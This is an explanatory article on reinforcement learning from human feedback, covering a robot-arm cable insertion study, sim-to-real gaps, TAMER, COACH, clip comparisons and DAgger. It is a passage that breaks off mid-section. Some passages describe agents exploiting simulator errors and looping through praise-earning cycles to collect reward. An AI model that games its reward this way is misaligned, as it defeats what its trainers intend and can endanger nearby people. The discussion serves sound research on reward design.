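# Human feedback for reinforcement learning agents in real, unpredictable environments

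## How an agent learns in a live environment, and what people can tell it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. Much of the field's early fame came from games and simulators, where an agent can fail millions of times without breaking anything. Robots, coding assistants and chatbots can also learn where people use them, but there failures do damage, attempts are scarce, and often no instrument can measure whether the job went well. People provide the missing feedback by praising the agent, correcting it, taking over its controls, marking its attempts as successes or failures, or simply reacting to what it did. An algorithm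 then uses those signals to change the agent's behaviour.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, argue that the famous successes of reinforcement learning depended on two conditions: the agent could practise at length in the target environment or an accurate simulator, and the environment changed little afterwards. For example, an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo learned entirely in simulation, and its developers then stopped it from learning further. A robot in a workshop or an assistant on someone's phone often has neither advantage.

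### A robot arm and a USB cable

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, taught a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable from a table, plug it into a computer motherboard and let go. Plugging in the cable is difficult because the arm must align the connector precisely and push hard enough to overcome friction. Tests with similar connectors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) showed that an error of 1 mm can cause consistent failure.

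The *state* is the situation as the agent receives it. Here it consists of camera images of 128 by 128 pixels and readings of the arm's position and gripper. The gripper can hide the connector tip from the cameras, so the images give only part of the true state. Researchers call such problems partially observable. The *action* is a small movement of the hand, plus a choice to open the gripper, close it or leave it alone. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in a given state. Here it is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible movements, and training adjusts that network.

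The *reward* is 1 when the connector is fully in the slot and the gripper has released it, and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper use. Luo and colleagues trained a *reward classifier*, a second network that detects success from the images, to determine when to give the reward of 1. They typically used 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which an operator could collect in about five minutes.

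Adding up the rewards of one attempt gives the *return*, usually with a discount γ slightly below 1 for each step that passes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 and one after 100 steps about 0.37, so training favours quick insertions.

When a reward arrives only at the end, it is unclear which of the hundred small movements earned it. The *value function* V(s) estimates the future return from state s under the current policy. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

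This example uses invented numbers and ignores the discount. The connector is resting on the rim of the slot. Sliding it left leads to success 80% of the time, and pushing it down 30% of the time. The current policy slides 60% of the time and pushes 40% of the time, so the state's value is V = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Sliding therefore has an advantage of +0.2 and pushing has one of −0.3, so an update makes sliding more frequent.

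A network called a *critic* learns these estimates from experience. After each movement, training moves Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Repeated updates carry the value of a successful insertion back, step by step, to the grasp that made it possible.

To learn, an agent needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. For a real arm, this can mean moving somewhat randomly next to a circuit board, so Luo and colleagues put a controller between the policy and the motors to limit how hard the arm could press. Engineers can also reduce how much of the task the agent has to explore. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which covers industrial connectors with a tolerance of only 0.2–0.4 mm, scripts the approach and coarse alignment so that the agent learns only the final insertion.

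Experience on such a machine is hard to collect, so it matters which experience an algorithm can reuse. *On-policy* methods learn from attempts by the current version of the policy, and those attempts are out of date after an update. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from older attempts and from data that people provide, which they store in a *replay buffer*. Luo and colleagues used an off-policy method with two buffers and drew half of every training batch from each. One buffer started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other held the robot's own attempts. An operator also took over the controls when the arm got stuck, and those corrections went into both buffers.

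After two and a half hours of training, the policy succeeded 100% of the time, taking 6.7 seconds per attempt. A policy that only imitated a comparable amount of human data succeeded 26% of the time and took twice as long per attempt. These results are for one cable on one bench, whereas conditions in a workshop change.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Some of the trouble is chance. Given the same push, the same plug may go in or jam because of a speck of dirt. This limits how often a trained policy can succeed, and it makes each trial weak evidence of how good the policy is. Telling a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% takes about 200 attempts with each, on the usual statistical conventions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adds chaotic processes, in which tiny differences at the start grow large. A policy fitted too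 closely to its training runs can then fail unpredictably from a slightly different starting point.

An agent can also fail in situations absent from its training. The network outputs a movement for any image, even one of an unfamiliar plug under a new lamp, but the movement may not make sense. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the visual surroundings of a silk-grasping task, and the success rates of policies trained on real-robot data dropped to between 9% and 70%. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) regard such gaps as inevitable, because the world is always more complex than any agent inside it. They single out rare events with severe consequences, which an agent may treat as impossible.

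Conditions also change over time. Gears wear, cameras shift out of alignment, and a policy that used to succeed every time gets worse even though its network hasn't changed. Old experience also becomes misleading, because a replay buffer full of attempts with the unworn arm teaches movements that no longer suit the worn one. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy frozen after training failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They also count a change of goal as a change in conditions. If a factory decides that the cable must go into a different slot, the physics stays the same but the reward changes, and the old policy still performs the old task.

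People also react to the agent. A worker may notice that the arm fumbles cables lying at an angle and start laying them straight. The success rate rises, but the policy gets no more practice with angled cables, so the failures return with the next worker, who doesn't know to straighten them. Behdin and colleagues point out that recommendation systems cause such changes on a large scale. By repeatedly suggesting one sort of content, they change what their users want, and therefore the environment in which the policy has to work. Gazi and colleagues note that people may remove a health app that prompts them too often, which ends both the learning and the treatment.

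Behdin and colleagues conclude that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment and no perfect policy is within reach. This makes safety harder to check, because engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before deployment, while a policy that keeps changing is soon no longer the one they tested. They reply that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. That seems right, but it shows that both options need monitoring and doesn't settle how often to update. Gazi and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which the agent learns during a deployment, and people then analyse the data and deploy a revised system for the next round.

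### Why simulation does not remove the problem

The obvious alternative is to train entirely in a simulator, and the case for doing so has become stronger. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one simulated hexagonal insertion task, and it then succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were new to it. Hu and colleagues did something similar for cloth and plastic bags, which had long been difficult for this approach, and averaged 91% success on five real tasks. On silk, their simulation-trained policy kept a 100% success rate under the visual changes that made policies trained on real data fail.

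Both results depended on a lot of measurement beforehand. Ma and colleagues started each trial with the part already in the gripper, and they calibrated the hole's position by guiding the arm to it by hand. On a hexagonal hole with 0.02 mm of clearance, success fell from 20 out of 20 to 11 out of 15 when they deliberately added an error of 2 to 3 mm to that position. Hu and colleagues matched their simulated fabrics to measurements of real ones and adjusted the simulated images to match how their cameras rendered colour. Without the camera step, success on all five tasks was 0%.

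Aljalbout and colleagues explain where the remaining gap between simulation and reality comes from. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with simplified friction, whereas real materials deform, stick and slip. Simplified fluid models cannot fully capture turbulence and complex flows. Simulators also rarely include worn parts or warm motors. Training can make matters worse, because a policy may earn its simulated reward by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that skill is useless in the real world or dangerous to people nearby.

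Simulated people are even cruder, and most are simple agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. In software, too, the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of how the company Cursor trains its coding assistant. Developers can model the user, but the model's errors introduce errors into the training.

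### The kinds of feedback

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and found a far wider range of feedback than the choice between two outputs used in most language-model training. One of their examples is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things. Showing it the right shelf, or commenting on the wrong one, gives it more information than picking the better of two recordings. People usually give full demonstrations, such as showing the robot the shelf, before the agent starts to practise. Once it is acting, they mostly give the following kinds of feedback.

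| Feedback | What the person does | Information per signal | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Judges behaviour as good or bad without showing what to do instead | At most 1 bit for good/bad, about 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | Seconds, if the person watches live | Steady attention, little skill |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts or answers | At most 1 bit | Until both attempts are over, often much longer | Two attempts for every judgement |
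| Correction or intervention | Improves an action, takes over the controls, or blocks a movement | High for a replacement action; at most 1 bit for a bare block | Almost none | A capable operator standing by |
| Outcome label | Marks a finished attempt as a success or failure | At most 1 bit, with no hint of which step mattered | Until the attempt ends | Low, and lower once a reward classifier does the judging |
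| Implicit feedback | Carries on: keeps an edit, repeats a request, gives up | Usually little, and ambiguous; more if the user writes a reply | Minutes to hours | Nearly nothing for the user, much engineering for the developer |

The bits are upper limits. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) supplies a way of thinking about them, by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person who says "good" has in effect preferred what the agent did to what they expected of it, and the probability of praise is

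P(good) = exp(β·r(done)) / [exp(β·r(done)) + exp(β·r(expected))]

Here r is the reward the person has in mind for each course of behaviour, and β measures how reliably their answers follow it. At β = 0 the answer is a coin toss and gives no information about r. Even a reliable judge gives little information when their answers are predictable. For example, a supervisor who praises 95% of attempts provides at most about 0.29 bits per judgement.

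A correction selects one movement out of an enormous range, so it can rule out far more. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes a stretch of behaviour better than it was, so every correction also contains a comparison. An operator can stand beside one robot arm and correct it, but corrections are not the best choice everywhere, because nobody can steer a chatbot's sentences by hand for a million users.

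### The loop, and where harm can enter

Whatever the feedback, the agent goes round the same loop. The right-hand side of the diagram marks what can go wrong at each step.

```
┌─► Act ................... an untried action damages something
│     ↓                     or hurts someone
│   Collect feedback ...... the signal is late, mistaken or malicious
│     ↓
│   Convert to a signal ... the number rewards something nobody wanted
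│     ↓
│   Update the policy ..... one skill improves and another decays
│     ↓
└── Redeploy .............. a fault reaches users before anyone
                            has noticed it
```

A reward classifier with a low error rate can still give mostly undeserved rewards early in training. Luo and colleagues report that their classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate. If a classifier wrongly passes 5% of failures and checks each attempt once, and a beginner policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the classifier will give about five undeserved rewards for every deserved one. Training will then strengthen the behavior that produced them. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where a classifier made such mistakes.

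Cursor takes about five hours to turn its users' reactions into a new version of its model and test it, so it can release a fix on the same day as the complaint. However, a fault that the tests miss reaches users just as quickly.

### How this differs from ordinary RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, became widely known with ChatGPT, and its ordinary form keeps people away from the agent at work. Paid raters compare stored answers, usually two to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop that follows. The policy answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and a penalty discourages the policy from straying too far from the model it started as:

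training signal = reward model's score − λ × drift from the starting model

The drift is a KL divergence, which measures how differently the two models assign probability to possible texts, and λ sets its weight.

Because no user takes part in any of this, a terrible answer harms nobody. Developers can also check raters against one another, and a rater can compare two answers to the same prompt, which a user can seldom do. However, the rater doesn't find out whether the code ran or the advice helped.

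Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object that such judgements are static and cut off from the goals of real users. They had a language model sort the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Messages that retried a request and included some feedback on the previous answer made up 26.51% of the total, and praise made up 1.25%. Live feedback is therefore plentiful but skewed towards problems, because people write back when something is wrong, while users who are satisfied or have given up tend to leave or change the subject. Jin and colleagues trained their own models on stored conversations, with another model's answers in place of the originals, so their results are evidence about the value of this feedback but provide little evidence about the risks of learning from it live.

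Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for moving beyond human-generated data. They expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. Jin and colleagues build on this argument, adding that for systems meant to assist people, much of that experience will be interaction with their users.

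## Learning from praise, criticism and comparisons

People can give evaluative feedback by button, slider or voice, even on a task they couldn't do themselves. The simplest way to use this feedback is to give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm a reward of +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, but this often fails because the algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most praise in total, which may not be the behaviour the person was trying to teach.

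### Why praise is not a reward

Suppose a man wants his dog to walk up the path to the house without trampling the flower bed. He praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the flowers. A learner that maximises total praise can walk up to the door, go back through the flowers, and get the praise for the path again. If each lap brings more praise than scolding, the lap is a *positive reward cycle*, and the learner does better by repeating it than by going indoors.

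Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people give feedback that creates such loops. They asked 39 people to watch virtual dogs take single steps on a small grid and to respond on a balanced scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, coded from −1 to +1. The responses around a six-step loop back to the starting square added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The average total for the loop was lower, at +0.67, and only 24 people gave a positive total, partly because people praised correct steps less once the dog had learned them. The dogs followed a script, so the experiments didn't test whether people would stop rewarding a dog that kept repeating the loop.

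*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) shows how much damage these loops can do. Of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. Eight had Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game, and still praised more than they criticised. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step and the discount γ is 0.99, repeating it forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. To compete with that, a trainer would have to give a very large reward for reaching the goal, and with γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

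Knox and Stone then took recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and used a standard algorithm to maximise the reward that the model predicted. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The people had trained an agent that ignored future reward, so they never saw the car loop and could not object to it. That makes the test somewhat harsh, but an agent in use may also find a loop while nobody is watching.

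Programmers know how to write rewards that an agent can't accumulate by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard method, which gives every state a fixed "potential" and rewards only changes in it. For example, if the potential is minus the number of steps to the door and γ is 1, a step closer earns +1 and a step away earns −1, so the rewards around any loop add up to zero. People's feedback doesn't cancel out this way. In the first dog experiment, a group of 17 people tended to praise the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door.

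The other way to remove the loops is to make the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0 it considers only the response to its next action, so rewards from future laps don't count. Knox and Stone point out that earlier systems had already moved in this direction, often with γ between 0.7 and 0.9, without explaining why. The prosthetic arm controller that Pilarski and colleagues trained from human reward in 2011 was also short-sighted, despite having γ = 0.99. It acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, the controller learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent and got worse when it was not.

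A short-sighted agent learns which step the trainer likes in each place, but not where the trainer wants it to end up, so it cannot plan a new route when the old one is blocked. Knox and Stone partly solved this by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the praise, and in simple grid worlds people successfully taught agents that looked ahead. The problem returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, as learners in larger worlds may have to do.

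### TAMER: predicting the trainer's response

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the best-known short-sighted method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Their argument is that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who scolds a robot for turning towards the stairs does so because of the fall that would follow. The feedback therefore works as a label on the action, and the agent only has to learn to predict the label:

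1. In state s, the agent computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action a. This is its prediction of the trainer's feedback.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds with feedback h, the agent computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts its model to make the error smaller.
4. If the trainer stays silent, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may be looking away or may have finished.

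The agent needs no random exploration as long as the trainer knows what good behaviour looks like. Criticism lowers the agent's prediction for a bad action until another action has the highest prediction, and the agent tries that one next.

Step 3 is harder when the agent acts quickly, because people take time to react. TAMER therefore divides each response among recent actions, according to how likely each was to have prompted it. In the car task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that responses came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the event, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses the button just as a new action begins, the action from the previous 0.15 seconds gets no credit because it is too recent to fall within the range. The action before it covers a quarter of the range and gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

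Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The closest comparable learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. A genetic algorithm reached more than 586,000 lines, but only after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In the car task, which had 19 trainers, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes, and about equally well after that. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. So people can use this method to give an agent a fast start, but the agent stops improving when the trainer has no more useful feedback to give.

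Early versions of TAMER used simple linear models, which work poorly on camera images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced them with a neural network. They first trained part of the network to compress game images, which left fewer connections to adjust using human feedback. They also stored all the feedback in a replay buffer and reused it. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving around 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER and two standard deep learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time. This is good evidence that people can judge play that is better than their own, though it comes from one game with four possible actions.

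Trainers also press the wrong button. *Policy shaping*, a method that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, allows for this by treating each "right" or "wrong" as fallible evidence. If a trainer gives correct verdicts with probability C, and has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the probability that the action is good is

P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and two net votes in favour, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. One mistaken "wrong" lowers it to 80%. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from an ordinary reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. It can thus combine a person's opinion with its own experience if the task has a measurable reward.

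### Praise depends on what the agent usually does

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback on an action in a given situation depends on how the agent normally behaves, contrary to what TAMER and policy shaping assume. The researchers asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at it. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared people's responses to the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to +50.

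| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median | The step compared with earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Better |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | The same |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Worse |

People praised a step when the dog had previously done worse, but criticised the same step when the dog had previously done as well or better. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage, which compares an action with the current policy's average.

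For example, suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the agent almost always picks the worst action, its average is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5 and earns praise. Once the agent has adopted the middle action, its average is 5 and the advantage is 0, so the trainer stops praising it. When the agent favours the best action, its average is about 10, so returning to the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5 and draws criticism. The trainer has been consistent but has given three different responses to the same action. A TAMER model, which is designed to learn a single correct value for the action, would average these responses or follow the most recent one.

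The experiment supports this theory only in part. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it the harshest average response. Its score did not differ significantly from the good dog's, so the order of those two may be due to chance. But the clearly negative response to unchanged behaviour suggests that people also judge an agent against the standard they want it to reach.

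### COACH: using praise as the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It puts the person in the place of the critic network, so that feedback adjusts the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the learning step and f is the person's feedback. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for how seldom the agent tries some actions, so each trial of an action it chooses one time in ten has ten times the effect it would have without the division.

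If the feedback matches the advantage on average, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. To give such feedback, the trainer has to guess the policy's probabilities from the agent's behaviour, because they cannot see them directly.

A robot that decides 30 times a second has made many decisions by the time a person responds. COACH handles this with an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent decisions in which older ones fade. Writing g for the term ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), the algorithm does the following at every step t:

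e ← λ · e + g(t − d)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The number d corrects for reaction time, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They set d to six steps of 33 milliseconds, or 0.198 seconds, so feedback skips decisions that are too recent for a person to have reacted to. The trace covers slower reactions by spreading the feedback over earlier decisions. With λ = 0.95, a decision's share of the feedback halves roughly every 0.45 seconds of its age, which suits a comment on what the robot has just done. With λ = 0.9999, halving takes nearly four minutes, so a single reward can strengthen a whole sequence of decisions.

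### Trials on a wheeled robot

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, or do nothing. A trainer used a game controller to give it feedback of −1, +1 or +4, and COACH used the long trace for +4. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes.

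In one of these exercises, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when the robot arrived. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this, as expected, because it cannot reward a long history of actions. It learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn to go back and forth between the two objects, because training with the cylinder made it forget part of what it had learned about the ball.

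MacGlashan and colleagues then constructed a case in which TAMER consistently unlearned a behaviour. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. Suppose, for example, that the model had learned to predict a reward of 6 for staying and 4 for driving. A single reward of 1 would lower its estimate for staying, and once that estimate fell below 4, the robot would drive forward. In COACH, by contrast, positive feedback always strengthens the action.

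These trials show that the method can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but they give little evidence of how reliably it does so. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH interprets feedback, and the paper describes the results as qualitative. Another weakness of COACH is that if a trainer keeps praising a mediocre habit out of politeness, each "good" strengthens the habit further, whereas TAMER's estimate would settle at the level of the praise.

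Which method works better therefore depends on the trainer. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with artificial feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumptions. They also cite evidence that some people mostly reward, some mostly punish and some hardly respond. Experimenters could even change what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. An algorithm for the public would have to infer how each trainer gives feedback.

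*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. Its agents learned tasks in the video game Minecraft directly from the screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, because random behaviour would make it hard for people to see what the agent has learned. It also stores short stretches of experience, each ending in a response from the trainer, and replays them. This saves human effort but does not fully fit the theory behind COACH. The algorithm corrects for an older policy having chosen the actions, but the trainer also gave the stored praise relative to that older policy, and might now criticise the same action.

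### Comparing short clips

Asking people to compare two attempts removes some of this ambiguity, because they can see both the behaviour and the thing they are comparing it with. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. Their system showed a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. It then fitted a reward function r(s, a) to the answers with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

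P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. If a person chooses the second, training raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers them in the other. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise r. To save effort, the system fitted several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues write that people might need to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Reward models in ordinary RLHF use the same basic formula.

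Unlike TAMER, this method looks ahead, so loops can be a problem again. Comparisons between clips of the same length also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both sums equally. The zero point matters in a task that can end early, since a small reward for every step gives the agent an incentive to dawdle, and a small punishment gives it an incentive to finish quickly, even by failing. Developers have to settle this themselves, for example by making all episodes equally long.

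Comparing is easier than scoring when quality is visible but has no natural scale. Many people could pick the steadier of two simulated robots' walks, but few could say whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Comparisons also help when a robot has so many joints that nobody could demonstrate the movement or judge it joint by joint. However, developers have to choose a suitable length for the clips that people compare, because viewers may miss the consequences of an action if the clips are too short.

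The method is poorly suited to fast physical tasks. Warnell and colleagues point out that it needed a simulator running in the background and around 10 million steps of practice. At the TurtleBot's 33 milliseconds per step, one robot would have to drive continuously for nearly four days, whereas COACH needed two minutes per behaviour. A comparison also comes too late to prevent an accident. Some newer robot systems get comparisons from operator takeovers instead of clips, treating each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's.

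### How far later work confirms these results

The finding about people has the broadest support. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, a journal article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, follows up their garden experiments and reaches the conclusion in its title. Other researchers had already noticed related patterns. Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Isbell and colleagues put a software agent called Cobot into an online chat community, where it learned from many users' feedback, and reported difficulties as that feedback diminished. An algorithm that treats less praise as lower reward will rate its behaviour as worse, when people may simply have come to expect that behaviour. A missing thumbs-up in a chatbot is ambiguous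 in the same way.

The evidence for the algorithms is narrower. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH showed that the ideas work with neural networks and raw images, but they were tested in video games. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey still presents TAMER, policy shaping, COACH and Deep TAMER as examples of interactive human feedback. Of these four, it reports a formal guarantee only for COACH, which is the local convergence described above.

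Recent studies with real users let people say more than "good" or "bad". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses demonstrations and corrections in ordinary language to revise a robot arm's objective. In one-hour sessions, participants corrected the arm's behaviour and saw how each correction changed its next planned movement. By the end, FLEX had learned what the users wanted, while the performance of competing methods declined as they picked up irrelevant features. Participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the competing methods produced erratic movements. The researchers tested the corrections on the physical arm separately, combining them with demonstrations that experts had recorded on it.

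## Learning from a human who takes over the controls

A person who can operate a robot can take over its controls and show it what it should have done. The simplest way to learn from such data is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the person's action in each recorded state. It often fails on long tasks because errors compound. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One slip also raises the chance of another above 1%, because it can leave the robot in a state that the demonstrations rarely cover. For example, people demonstrating how to insert a connector keep it in line with the slot, so the training data contains few images of a connector jammed crookedly against the rim.

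*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit. This is because the first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case every step after it is also wrong. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 mistakes, whereas a policy that kept its 0.1% error rate everywhere would average 0.1.

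### Collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
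4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can also control a random share of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant situations. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + a constant

J is the expected total cost of a run, and ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, for example because the connector falls off the table, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning. The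 proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a kind of loss function that neural networks generally don't have. The bound therefore explains why DAgger helps, but it doesn't guarantee a success rate on a real robot.

DAgger is awkward for human experts. While the learner drives a car, the person has to label the correct actions by turning a steering wheel that has no effect, so they can't feel whether their steering works. If the algorithm gives them control at random moments, the car seems to respond late, and they may change how they steer. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The learner drives until the person sees trouble and takes control. The person then steers the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during these recoveries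 to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner got more control. They then used a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the real car for firm conclusions. They also rule out the method for tasks in which people can't recognise danger and react quickly.

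The takeovers also helped the researchers map where the policy was unsafe. They trained several networks side by side and recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over, then set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these readings. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in states with disagreement above the threshold as when it started in states with disagreement below it.

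HG-DAgger still only imitates. It discards what the robot did while the person was watching, does nothing to discourage the actions the person overrode, and cannot become better than the person. Reinforcement learning can address all three limitations, though researchers disagree about which part of a takeover to learn from.

### Turning a takeover into a training signal

Suppose the arm pushes a connector down onto the rim of its slot, and the operator takes over, lifts the connector, slides it left and lets go of the controls. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues used for the USB task described earlier, stores the operator's movements as ordinary experience. The critic update described there amounts to reducing the error

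[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))]²

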